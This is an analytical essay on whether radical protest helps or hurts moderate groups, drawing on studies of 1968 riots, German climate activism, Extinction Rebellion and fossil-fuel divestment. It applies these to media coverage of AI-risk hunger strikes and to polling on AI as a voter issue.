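The last comparison uses rain as a natural experiment. After King's assassination on April 4, 1968, 137 protests turned violent, nearly all within a week. Rain keeps people indoors, and a wet week in April should not otherwise affect how a county votes in November. If wetter counties had less unrest and then voted more Democratic, the unrest plausibly reduced the Democratic vote in drier counties. As a check, Wasow looked at rain earlier and later that month, when there were few or no such protests, and found no significant link between rain and the vote.

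This is good evidence that violent protest cost Democrats votes, but the size of the loss is uncertain. The estimates based on rain are at least three times as large as those from the simpler comparison for the same month. Simple comparisons may understate the loss. The rain estimates may also be less precise than they look, since one storm can soak hundreds of neighboring counties that vote alike for other reasons. Wasow used a loss of about 2 points when he simulated the 1968 election without the 137 protests. The Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, won about 75 percent of the simulations, assuming that every vote he lost to the unrest went to Richard Nixon.

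The evidence linking coverage to votes is weaker than the evidence for either finding alone. Wasow had no county-level measure of news, so he could not estimate how much of the change in votes came from what people read. He also did not separately estimate how police violence changed votes. The Democratic Party is only a stand-in for moderate civil rights groups, which could have lost public support while the party gained, or the reverse.

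Ryan Enos, a political scientist, advised caution about applying Wasow's results today. He told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the riots happened when racial tension was near its peak and that they were far more destructive than recent unrest. Blocking an office door in San Francisco resembles those riots even less. Wasow's results for nonviolent protest may be more relevant to it, but most of those protests were about a cause that already had millions of supporters.

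### German coverage of two climate groups

More recently, *From disruptive protests to disrupted news frames* (Meyer, Farjam and colleagues, 2025) compared coverage of Fridays for Future and Last Generation in 6,632 articles from 21 German news sources with different political leanings. The researchers used software to identify each article's frames, or ways of presenting an issue, and its emotional language, then refined the results by closer reading.

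Outlets of all kinds, including those on the left, focused on extremism and crime when covering Last Generation. Quality newspapers presented Fridays for Future's goals as a matter of climate justice. Conservative and right-leaning outlets, including the national dailies FAZ and Bild, used the angriest language, even about Fridays for Future, according to Climate Matters.

The wider project also covered about 3,200 articles from 19 Australian outlets. According to conference notes on Snurblog, language about disruptive movements was more extreme in both countries, although the words differed.

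Stories about a radical act do not always hurt moderates. Mayrhofer and colleagues found that support for Fridays for Future rose in comments at left-leaning outlets and fell in comments at right-leaning ones. The difference may depend on how an outlet covers the moderates. Readers who know Fridays for Future from articles about its goals can contrast it with a group that appears in crime stories. Readers have little reason to draw that contrast when their newspaper treats both groups as criminals, as right-wing populist outlets tend to. This explanation fits both studies, but neither tested it.

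The German comparison also can't show how much of the difference in coverage comes from tactics. The two groups differ in size, in their demands, and in when they were most active. Blockades are often illegal, so a reporter who mentions crime may just be describing what happened. Comparing articles about one group before and after it changed its tactics would provide better evidence.

*Mediatized Radical Flank Effects*, a 2025 conference paper by Hunger, Saldivia Gonzatti and Siebler, examines more directly whether radicals change the news about moderates. The authors combine records of protests by Last Generation and the German branch of Extinction Rebellion, another disruptive climate group, with reports from five national outlets between 2019 and 2024. They study how visible Fridays for Future was and how negatively the outlets presented it. Their models account for past coverage, which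 helps to separate the effect of a radical protest from a trend that had already begun. The abstract describes this design but gives no results.

Blockades have a positive radical flank effect on news coverage if they lead reporters to present Fridays for Future as the sensible alternative, and a negative one if reporters start to treat the group as part of the same problem. Either effect can appear before readers form an opinion. Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, because a climate summit could prompt both a blockade and an article about Fridays for Future in the same week.

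### An experiment on tone and tactics

Real articles about radicals and moderates differ in many ways, so Bechtoldt and colleagues wrote their own. A pilot study with 555 people confirmed that readers noticed the intended differences. In the main experiment, 1,907 people in Britain each read one report about climate activists. The activists behaved either moderately or radically, and the report's tone was either neutral or negative. Participants had just earned up to £2 in a counting task and could donate any share of it to a climate charity.

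| What participants read | Share of earnings donated | Acceptability of the behavior (0–100) | Effectiveness of the behavior (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral report | 22.9% | 52.5 | 39.3 |
| Negative report | 20.2% | 47.5 | 39.3 |
| Moderate behavior | 22.1% | 57.5 | 44.7 |
| Radical behavior | 20.9% | 42.4 | 34.0 |

The negative tone lowered donations by 2.6 percentage points, which narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.052). Radical behavior lowered donations by 1.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The tone made about the same difference whether the behavior was moderate or radical. Participants clearly noticed the tone, so if it affects donations at all, the effect of a single report is probably small.

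The charity had no part in the protest, so donating to it resembles supporting a moderate group and costs real money, although the experiment did not compare a radical group with a moderate one. Radical behavior probably changed donations by between -0.12 and +0.05 standard deviations. Simpson and colleagues found a gain of 0.14 in support for a moderate group, which is outside that range. People may say that they support moderates more without giving them more money. It is also possible that moderates benefit from the contrast with radicals only when people read a description of a moderate group, which these participants did not.

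The acceptability ratings suggest that hostile coverage could hurt moderates more than radicals. A negative tone reduced the acceptability of moderate behavior about four times as much as that of radical behavior. Bechtoldt and colleagues suggest that radical behavior already tells readers that someone has broken a norm, so harsh wording adds little. If a blockade makes reporters more hostile to a whole movement, its moderates may lose more acceptance than its radicals. But this result is exploratory, and the researchers asked about acceptability only after people had decided how much to donate, so it can't show that lower acceptability caused lower donations.

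### The hunger strikes against AI companies

On September 1, 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Days later, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, and Denys Sheremet began one outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Trazzi stopped after he fainted, but Reichstadter continued for 30 days. On November 23, 2026, Elliot Callender, 22, began another strike outside Anthropic, and he was still there on December 2. Many people would regard a hunger strike as more extreme than a petition, even though hunger strikers block nobody and harm only themselves.

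Reading a few articles allows a rough comparison of how much space reporters gave to the demands and who else appeared in the coverage. It can't establish how the press as a whole covered the strikes, but an analysis of hundreds of articles could.

SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) describes what the strikers were asking for in 4 of its 22 paragraphs. Reichstadter's three demands appear together near the end, after the article has reported that his last meal was chicken and pasta and that he coached Sheremet on nutrition over a video call. He wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives, to use its resources to halt the AI race through international negotiations, and to have its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explain why he believed he had the right to risk human lives.

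The article's choice of sources, however, departs from the protest paradigm. It quotes the three strikers and a supporter but no police, and it mentions a statement on extinction risk that Amodei had signed. Anthropic had not publicly responded to the protest, so the strikers were the main source.

Headlines in 2025 tended to describe the cause loosely. SF Standard's headline had the strikers "calling for an end to AI", although Reichstadter's sign demanded an end to the race to general intelligence. Wilkins used a similarly broad label in *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic's Headquarters*. The Telegraph went further and called the strikers "Anti-AI Doom Prophets", according to ArnoldIT's *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (2025). The Telegraph's article explained that technology leaders, including DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, had also warned of such dangers,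 but its headline left this out. By contrast, *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes outside the offices* (2025) put the danger first.

The 2026 headlines were more specific. Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, and Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI*, both named recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself better at making further improvements. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) mentioned a demand in its headline and devoted four consecutive paragraphs to Callender's eight conditions for ending the strike.

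Callender would leave if any one of four conditions were met. Anthropic could put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, or it could halt its AI work and spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. He would also leave if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours, or if he found a better use for his time. Coverage of demands like these may not help moderates. Some readers might think PauseAI's call for a temporary pause is modest by comparison, but others might conclude that people who worry about AI are eccentric.

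Neither SF Standard nor Davis mentions PauseAI, ControlAI or any similar group, so their readers had no moderate group to compare with the strikers. Davis mentions a public statement that criticized Anthropic, but attributes it to "accelerationists", who want faster AI development, and other figures in the field. A moderate group with a related complaint would have been easy to find, because nine days earlier Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) had criticized the same company on the same subject.

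*From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) discusses Callender's strike alongside the wider movement. It describes a gap between the urgency AI safety advocates feel and their openness to drastic measures. Readers can see from this that most advocates are not on hunger strike, which should make it easier to tell radicals from moderates. But it may not make the moderates look good, since readers could wonder why people who expect a catastrophe are behaving so calmly.

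Protesters can sometimes get a demand into a story that is mainly about spectacle. The journalist Farahn Morgan (2026) opened a feature on opposition to AI with Reichstadter's silver-framed glasses, calm expression and apparent frailty, but the same passage describes the demand on his chalkboard that Anthropic stop the race to general intelligence. Even when reporting on an arrest at a Stop AI protest, the San Francisco broadcaster KQED included Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 20 percent chance that AI could "wipe us out".

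Coverage of lawful protest can also remind people of the radicals. In March 2026, a group called Stop the AI Race marched to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Futurism quoted Trazzi, one of the organizers, on why AI that can improve itself might cause human extinction, then noted that Reichstadter was among the marchers and had been on hunger strike. Wilkins reported that, in an interview during that strike, Reichstadter had urged people to lock the AI companies' doors. Even if the march's tactics were moderate, readers could still connect it with a more radical activist.

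PauseAI did not appear in these two full reports on the hunger strikes, but it did appear in coverage of the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, because the suspect had joined its public server. Many people who first heard of the group that week will have done so through that coverage.

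## Causes that few people think about

When a cause gets little news coverage, a single story about a radical act can be most of what the public hears about it for months. The attention prediction is that radicals therefore help moderates most in neglected causes. Almost nobody notices the moderates' meetings and reports, so they have little public support to lose, and even unflattering publicity may lead some people to look for a lawful group. The opposing stigma prediction is that radicals do the most harm in these causes, because people who have never thought about the subject form their first impression from a blockade or an arrest, and a moderate group that contacts them later has to overcome it.

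Both predictions can come true at once. Suppose a series of blockades makes a cause much better known but less popular among people who know of it. For simplicity, suppose also that everyone who has heard of the cause either favors or opposes it.

| | Before the blockades | After the blockades |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the public that has heard of the cause | 10% | 50% |
| Share of those people who favor it | 60% | 30% |
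| Supporters, as a share of the whole public | 6% | 15% |
| Opponents, as a share of the whole public | 4% | 35% |

The number of supporters has more than doubled, which helps a moderate group that needs volunteers and donors. But a group that needs to win a referendum would now lose heavily, whereas before it had a narrow majority among people with an opinion. In this example, the number of supporters would fall only if fewer than 12 percent of the people who now know of the cause favored it.

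### Low salience is not the same as unfamiliarity

People can know an issue well and still rank it low. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) reports a survey in which 1,012 likely American voters picked the biggest and second biggest issues facing the country from a list. Only 2 percent picked abortion as either one, and only 2 percent picked education, though nearly all of the voters must have been familiar with schools.

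Attention to an issue can also fall while opinion about it stays the same. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change* compares two British surveys taken 14 months apart, before and during the pandemic. Attention to climate change on Twitter seems to have declined, but there was very little evidence that people had become less concerned about it.

The stigma prediction depends mainly on people being unfamiliar with the issue. Someone who already has a view of abortion won't form a first impression of it from a protest, though a protest may make them think about it more. The attention prediction requires only low salience, so it should work best for an issue that people understand but rarely think about. For an issue they have never heard of, radicals might bring both attention and stigma.

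### Whether protest raises salience

In April 2019, Extinction Rebellion blocked five road junctions in central London for ten days. Kenward and Brick (2024), in *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, analyzed a survey of 832 British adults before the action, 540 of them during it and 442 afterwards. The share who had heard of Extinction Rebellion rose from 9 to 50 percent, and concern about the environment rose by 0.16 standard deviations. In other polls they cite, which measured salience more directly, the share of people who ranked the environment among the country's three most important issues rose from about 17 percent just before the blockades to about 27 percent afterwards.

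The blockades may not have caused all of this. School strikes and a David Attenborough documentary also drew attention to the environment that year. People who learned Extinction Rebellion's name during the action did not become more concerned than people who never learned it. In a separate experiment with 1,441 people, reports about the first day of the blockades had no overall effect on concern. However, many people who never learned the group's name probably still heard about the blocked roads, and the jump in the polls coincided closely with the action. Extinction Rebellion collected the data and Kenward took part in the protest, but he and Brick registered most of their hypotheses before testing them.

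*Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* (Brehm and Gruhl, 2024) compares answers to a large, year-round German survey from shortly before and after 17 climate protests between 2016 and 2020, using 24,535 observations. In the two weeks after a protest, the share of people concerned about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher. The rise was 1.6 points after civil disobedience, such as coal mine blockades, and 1.0 after Fridays for Future school strikes, but the difference between the two could be due to chance.

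Concern rose most when fewer people had been concerned beforehand. That may be only because there were more people left to win over, so it is weaker evidence for the attention prediction than it seems. The table shows what the paper's estimates imply.

| Share already concerned | Estimated rise after a protest, in points | Rise as a share of unconcerned people |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.6 | 12% |
| 80% | 2.2 | 11% |
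| 90% | 0.8 | 8% |

On these figures, a protest wins over roughly a tenth of the unconcerned, whatever the initial level of concern. Protest may therefore be only slightly more persuasive when concern is low and more people are left to persuade. The data also include no neglected cause, since average weekly concern in the paper ranges from 65 to 95 percent. All 17 protests had appeared on the evening news of Germany's leading public broadcasters, and activists for an obscure cause might not get that coverage.

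Concern is also only loosely related to salience. Brehm and Gruhl included people who were only somewhat concerned in their count of concerned people, and found no reliable increase in high concern. A person can go from unconcerned to somewhat concerned without changing their vote.

Streyczek (2025), in *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support*, found no significant effect of 29 local protests by Last Generation in 2022. Strong worry about climate change rose by 3.2 points more in areas with a protest than elsewhere, but the margin of error is about 9 points, so the study could easily have missed an effect as small as Brehm and Gruhl's. The design also subtracts any change that areas with and without a protest have in common, so the estimate leaves out the effect of a blockade that makes the national news and worries people everywhere.

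Streyczek found that environmental concern rose a day or two before the protests. Last Generation seldom announced its protests, so people were probably not reacting to them in advance. Streyczek suspects that other news affected both local opinion and activists' readiness to protest. Studies that compare opinion before and after a protest may therefore credit the protest with the effects of other news. This is less of a concern for a global strike whose date organizers set well ahead.

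In the United States, protest seems to affect attention much more than opinion. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, found that protests generated substantial online activity but had almost no effect on political attitudes or votes. The exception was the Black Lives Matter protests after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, which changed views on racial discrimination and won votes for Democrats.

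Few of these researchers asked whether moderate groups benefit. Streyczek measured support for Germany's Green Party, a rough proxy for a moderate group, and estimated a gain of 1.3 points with a margin of error of about 6. The survey in *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* found that awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth. But Friends of the Earth was already a well-known charity, and people who become interested in a neglected cause after a blockade may not know of any moderate group to support.

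### How fossil fuel divestment changed the climate debate

Radicals can also draw attention to ideas that moderates have promoted without success. In 2019, the management scholars Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman published a study of Bill McKibben, the American environmentalist who founded the climate group 350.org. In 2012, McKibben launched a campaign for universities to sell their fossil fuel investments. The campaign was radical in its goals and rhetoric rather than its tactics. Other campaigners had argued for limits on carbon across all industries, while McKibben called the fossil fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One".

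The fossil-fuel divestment campaign had little financial effect. Few institutions sold their holdings, and fossil-fuel companies' share prices hardly reacted, according to Schifeling and Hoffman in The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate*. They wanted to know whether the campaign had changed the public debate instead.

Researchers used software to analyze about 42,000 articles on climate change from 300 newspapers between 2011 and 2015, according to the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*. The software mapped the people and issues in the articles as a network and scored how central each one was. The calculation involves eigenvectors, according to Roberts (2017) in *The McKibben effect*. In the usual method of this kind, an issue scores highly if it is connected to other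 high-scoring issues, so a carbon tax would gain more from appearing in articles about Congress than in articles about an obscure pressure group.

Schifeling and Hoffman tracked mentions of McKibben, 350.org and divestment, then looked at how the demand for divestment spread to articles that did not mention the activists, and what else in the debate had changed. Divestment was on the edge of the network until mid-2012. From late 2012 into 2013, it moved quickly toward the center, along with policies that moderates favored. Centrality scores for these traditionally liberal climate issues rose by 97 percent on average, and the score for a carbon tax rose by 134 percent. All of them fell in late 2014 and early 2015 but remained more central than before the campaign.

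Schifeling and Hoffman think McKibben's idea spread because other people could restate it in conventional terms. Financial journalists and investors began to discuss "stranded assets", meaning fossil fuel reserves that would lose their value if companies could not burn them. The governor of the Bank of England did too. Someone who read about them in *The Economist* could take the argument seriously without knowing or caring what McKibben had called the oil companies. If Schifeling and Hoffman are right, a radical idea can escape the stigma attached to radicals once other people adopt it.

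Naomi Klein's 2014 book *This Changes Everything*, which blames capitalism for climate change, had far less influence on the debate. Schifeling and Hoffman suggest that nobody could restate an attack on capitalism in terms that businesses would accept. This explanation is plausible, but they compared only two cases, and a book differs from a campaign on hundreds of campuses in many other ways.

The timing fits a radical flank effect, but other events could also explain the rise in scores. Hurricane Sandy struck New York in October 2012, and in June 2013 President Obama announced plans to limit carbon pollution from power plants. Severe weather and carbon pollution were among the issues whose scores rose. A high score doesn't mean approval, since an article attacking a carbon tax connects it to other issues just as an article praising it does. The study also did not measure whether any moderate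 organization gained members, money or influence.

The study is useful for neglected causes mainly because it separates the issue from the remedies. Americans had heard of climate change long before 2012, but the policies to address it were marginal in the news. Schifeling and Hoffman also expect this indirect route to be especially useful in polarized debates, where direct demands meet firm resistance, but an obscure issue is less likely to be polarized because most people have not yet taken sides.

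### How little research concerns obscure causes

Nearly all the research on radical flanks and the effects of protest concerns causes that most people already knew about, above all climate change, civil rights and animal rights. Gethin and Pons's revised paper, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, identifies 14 waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022, about the environment, gender, race, gun control, immigration, and national and international politics. A practical reason for this focus is that pollsters rarely ask about issues that nobody has heard of. As a result, existing studies hardly test either prediction on little-known causes, where the two predictions differ most.

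One experiment by Dasch and colleagues used an obscure dispute about food at university events. But participants would have recognized it as part of the environmental movement, and the researchers described both groups to them. This removed the scarcity of attention that the first prediction depends on.

*The Radical Flank Revisited* examines opposition to American hydroelectric facilities between 1987 and 2019, a subject few people follow closely. Whether the radical flank effect was positive or negative depended on how much discretion regulators had. In a technical field like this, radicals may matter more for their effect on a few officials than on the public.

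Searches for obscure ideas within well-known causes offer a little more evidence for the attention prediction. During the protests of 2014 and 2015 over police killings, Americans searched Google mainly for terms about police shootings and their victims. In 2020 they also looked up less familiar ideas, such as redlining, the discrimination by banks and insurers that produced segregated neighborhoods, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Black Lives Matter protests are shaping how people understand racial inequality*. However, people who look up a term don't necessarily come to agree with those who use it.

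Extinction Rebellion had less success with its demand for a citizens' assembly, in which about 100 randomly chosen people would consult experts and decide what to do about climate change. Before the protests, 13 percent of Kenward and Brick's participants gave no opinion on whether an assembly would do better than governments had, more than twice the share who gave no opinion on any other question. After ten days of blockades, support for the assembly had not reliably changed. In the experiment, a fairly neutral Daily Mail article reduced it slightly. The protests probably drew attention to the environment, which people already cared about, without making the assembly more popular.

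A better test would introduce people to a cause they had never heard of. Some participants would first read about a radical action and others about a lawful one, and weeks later everyone would hear from the same moderate group. Researchers would also need to record how many of those who read each account remembered the issue or had looked it up. No published study appears to have done this.

### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

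Campaigners on AI risk often treat it as a neglected cause, but the polling evidence is mixed. In Echelon Insights' survey of June 11 to 14, 2026, 1 percent of voters picked AI as the biggest issue facing the country, and another 3 percent picked it second. In an AP-NORC survey four months later, 35 percent of adults counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

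Two other polls used different versions of the question. Jain describes one that recorded voters' two top issues. In the other, the Pew Research Center asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*).

| Poll in 2026 | What respondents did | AI | Economic comparison |
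|---|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, June 11–14 | Picked the biggest issue from a list | 1% | Cost of living, 29% |
| Echelon Insights, June 11–14 | Picked the two biggest issues from a list | 4% | Cost of living, 46% |
| Jain, May 29–June 3 | Gave their two top issues | 6% | – |
| Daniller and colleagues, July 6–12 | Named one issue in their own words | Not among answers reaching 4% | Economy, 29% |
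| AP-NORC, October 8–12 | Could name several issues as most important | 35% | Economy, 85% |

The format of the question explains much of the gap between 1 and 35 percent. When voters can choose only one issue, they choose AI only if it matters more to them than the cost of living. Someone who ranks AI third is left out of Echelon Insights' figure for AI but can be counted in AP-NORC's. EconoTimes gives AP-NORC's figures for five issues, which add up to 337 percent, so the average respondent named more than three of those five. An open question like Pew's is also demanding, because people have to think of AI without a list to remind them.

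Both formats are valid, and they are useful for different purposes. The share of people who pick AI first is a rough guide to how many might switch their vote over it. The share who call it one of several important issues is a better guide to how many would pay attention to a candidate or campaign group that raised it. Some of the gap may also reflect real change, since AI was in the news a lot between June and October, but the polls' formats differ too much to show how large that change was.

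AI is far from a leading concern in these polls, and it ranked last of the five issues in AP-NORC's October survey. But other well-known issues rank about as low. In Echelon Insights' survey, 4 percent put AI first or second, compared with 6 percent for the environment and climate change, 4 percent for taxes and 3 percent for race relations. By this measure, American activists on climate change and racial equality also work on issues that few people consider top concerns, so research on their movements may be more relevant to AI than it would seem from how well known their causes are.

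Politicians may respond to what they think voters care about as much as to what voters actually care about. *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (Punchbowl News, 2026) reports that in April, 6 percent of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centers to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterm elections. The figure was about the same for Democratic and Republican staff.

### Data centers and jobs are different concerns

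All these polls ask about AI in general, or about AI and data centers together, so they overstate how much AI risk matters to voters. Jain's figures allow a rough correction. In that poll, 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only about 2 percent both thought so and ranked AI among their top two issues. Since 6 percent ranked AI that highly, about two-thirds of them must have had other reasons. Rounding makes these shares imprecise, but very few voters seem to consider AI risk a leading issue.

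Data centers are a more immediate concern for many people. EconoTimes reports that 30 percent of registered voters in a Gallup survey from October 1 to 19 called data center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. In the same survey, 47 percent said this about the situation in Iran. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as the leading issues in Gallup's results. As in AP-NORC's survey, voters did not have to choose between issues, so the 30 percent is not comparable with Echelon Insights' 1 percent.

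Most opposition to data centers seems to have little to do with what AI might become. Echelon Insights found that 62 percent of voters would oppose a data center for AI in their community, but 53 percent would also oppose one for services such as online search and video streaming. The mention of AI therefore accounts for at most about 9 points of the opposition. The pollster also found that 78 percent agreed that data centers strain the local power grid and 74 percent agreed that they use too much water. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans have become more concerned about AI's effects on the environment over the past year.

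A resident who objects to a data center's water use may be satisfied if the company recycles the water or builds in another county. Neither change would reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. The local campaign and PauseAI can still help each other for a time, because delays to data centers could slow AI development. But a resident who wins the local dispute has no further reason to support PauseAI.

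Concern about jobs also leads to different demands. A worker who fears replacement might want retraining, income support or limits on automation in one industry. In Jain's poll, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two that AI has affected most. This fits Jain's view that AI remains an abstract danger to most people until they see its effects in their own lives. It also suggests that jobs could quickly become a more prominent issue for voters while extinction still seems remote to them.

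### Which prediction fits AI risk better

AI is already a familiar subject. In Echelon Insights' survey, only 23 percent of voters said they never use it, and 80 percent had an opinion on whether it would help or harm humanity. Few Americans will form their first impression of AI from a blockade outside OpenAI's offices. The groups that campaign on AI risk are much less familiar, as are their remedies, such as an international ban on superintelligence. The stigma prediction is therefore more of a worry for PauseAI's reputation than for public concern about AI.

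In a survey by Daniller and colleagues, 51 percent of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy. Party loyalty is therefore little help in judging AI activist groups, so people could be quick to judge the cause by the first activists they notice.

If the divestment campaign is a guide, moderates are most likely to gain from radicals' publicity when they have a proposal that businesses and officials can discuss in terms they already use. Independent safety testing of AI models is such a proposal, because insurers and regulators already test other products for safety. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be harder to put in those terms, so it may be more like Klein's attack on capitalism than McKibben's call for divestment.

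## Timing within the rise and fall of public attention

Public interest in a cause can grow within weeks and disappear within a year, so a blockade might help moderates at one point and hurt them at another.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of these swings in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). He argued that American domestic problems tend to leap into prominence, stay there briefly, and then fade while still largely unsolved. He was not writing about radical flanks, but each of the five stages in his cycle suggests something about them.

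In the pre-problem stage, conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed. Radicals have a small audience because reporters have no running story that a minor blockade would fit into, and this may lead activists to escalate. Michaël Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in 2025, told Transformer that a small, brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him and that he wanted to do something harder to ignore.

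Dramatic events then bring alarmed discovery, in which the public becomes worried about the problem and confident that someone can solve it soon. Downs gives the American riots of 1965 to 1967 as an example, so radicals can set off this stage themselves. Wasow's results suggest that gaining attention this way can lose votes. Once the news covers an issue every day, another blockade adds less attention, and it may take coverage from moderates just as officials are looking for a proposal. But the contrast with radicals could be especially useful to moderates at this point, because officials who feel they must do something can choose the milder demand.

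Next, people realize how much they would have to give up to solve the problem. Cars cause much of the smog in cities, for example, but millions of people want to keep driving. Radicals usually ask for the largest sacrifices, so opponents can present those demands as what the whole movement's program would really require. Moderates may still benefit if they ask for less and people believe they would stop there.

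Public interest declines as people get discouraged, avoid a threatening subject or become bored, and as a newer issue draws their attention. A dramatic protest might win back people who are bored, but it gives those who feel threatened another reason to look away. In the post-problem stage, interest revives only occasionally, but average attention stays higher than before the cycle, and the programs that governments set up at the peak usually survive. Moderates who have a role in those programs have something to lose if officials associate them with radicals.

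Downs expected only some problems to follow this course. They tend to harm only a minority directly, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and lack drama or have lost it. Drama matters, Downs wrote, because much of the public consumes news as entertainment (quoted in a student guide to the model, Simonpoli 2023). AI risk partly fits this description. Many people find AI useful, and because the catastrophe hasn't happened, they have no daily suffering to remind them of the risk. However, new models and security incidents could keep the subject dramatic for longer than most.

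### Objections to the cycle

Downs based his stages on his impressions of environmental politics. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In areas with enough data on both sides of the peak, activity was on average 66 percent higher after it than before, which supports Downs's claim that public attention has effects that last after it fades. Government activity peaked during or just after the peak in public concern. A moderate group that starts drafting its proposal when the public becomes worried may therefore finish too late.

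The same data show that issues can return. Of all the organizational changes in natural resources policy, 26 percent came in the 1930s, 8 percent in the 1950s and 29 percent between 1970 and 1982. News coverage of climate change has also come in several waves. Some issues, such as sustainable development, have instead gained coverage in steps without returning to their old lows.

Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs leaves unclear whether people realize the costs before the government acts or only afterwards, when officials try to carry out a new law. If people realize them beforehand, radicals who make the costs vivid could help to kill a reform that moderates want. Afterwards, the same radicals can do less damage because an agency with a budget and staff already exists.

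An issue can also lose attention without anyone thinking about the cost of solving it. In Hilgartner and Charles Bosk's model, the media and other public arenas have room for only so many problems at once, so a war can push out an issue that people were still eager to solve. Nisbet and Huge (2006) used 25 years of news coverage of plant biotechnology, a technical subject like AI, to study similar forces, including competition from other issues, lobbying of the media, reporters' need for a story, and the kind of policy arena in which the debate takes place. If they are right, activists planning a protest would learn more from the congressional calendar than from Downs's stages.

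Activists also have trouble planning around the attention cycle, because they have to choose their tactics before they can know whether a drop in public interest is the start of a long decline or a quiet month.

### "Waves of Contention"

In *Waves of Contention*, Robnett and colleagues studied radical flanks in the American civil rights, animal rights and AIDS movements before, during and after a wave of contention, meaning a period of intense protest. A wave may not coincide with public attention, since protesters can stay active after news coverage fades. Besides radicals and moderates, the researchers identified a conservative flank of organizations that help connect a movement with state officials.

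| Period | State repression | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Before or at the peak of the wave | Significant | Radicals have no positive effect, and neither do strong ties to them |
| After the peak or after concessions | Absent | Moderates and conservatives benefit from distancing themselves from radicals |

The two findings differ in both timing and repression, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of timing. Neither covers the peak of a wave without heavy repression, which may be the most common situation for reform movements in democracies. Robnett and Trammell had argued earlier that radicals help most at the peak of activism, before a movement wins concessions, and that could still be true where repression is light.

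Researchers can date the start of the later period from either the peak of activism or the winning of concessions, and the choice matters for the civil rights movement. Congress passed the main laws in 1964 and 1965, years before the violent protests of April 1968. A researcher who uses concessions would place those protests well after the turning point. One who uses the intensity of protest might place them at or near the peak, and so draw the opposite conclusion about timing.

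Three movements is also a very small sample. If timing had no influence and each movement were as likely to fit a prediction as not, all three would fit by chance one time in eight. The researchers also considered repression, how well the radicals were organized, and whether a movement had conservative organizations, so they had more conditions than movements. They used the same three movements to illustrate their concepts and to test their theory. Their finding about distancing is more credible than their finding about timing because it agrees with the Austrian experiment.

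Following one campaign over time avoids some of these problems. Faunalytics' *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The 'Radical Flank Effect'* summarizes a study of Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, which formed in 1999 to close Europe's largest animal-testing laboratory. Many of the laboratory's business partners cut ties with it, often citing ethical reasons, but people at the laboratory told the researchers that the partners mainly feared attacks by the campaign's radical wing. Once the authorities cracked down, that fear faded and the businesses came back. Public approval of the campaign fell as violence increased, even while companies were giving in. The best time to pressure a company may therefore be a bad time to win over the public.

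### Attention to AI risk since 2023

No one seems to have published a monthly count of searches and news articles about human extinction from AI for the whole period since 2023. A good history of attention to AI risk would start from such a count. Without one, it has to rely on events, protests and a few polls.

The first burst of public attention to AI came in 2023. The Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause, PauseAI formed, and President Biden issued an executive order on AI that October. Transformer reports that Britain's AI Security Institute hired technical staff from leading companies and became a model for similar bodies elsewhere. In 2024 the European Union passed its AI Act. By late 2025, President Trump had rescinded Biden's order and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of its law.

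Protests remained small in these years. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US said in 2024 that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". The hunger strikes of September 2025 and the firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April 2026 brought bursts of news coverage, though many Americans probably gave them little attention.

Public attention surged in September 2026 when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned of extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* (2026) describes how Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer in Britain, helped organize an emergency protest in response. The surge came before the protest, so the protest didn't cause it.

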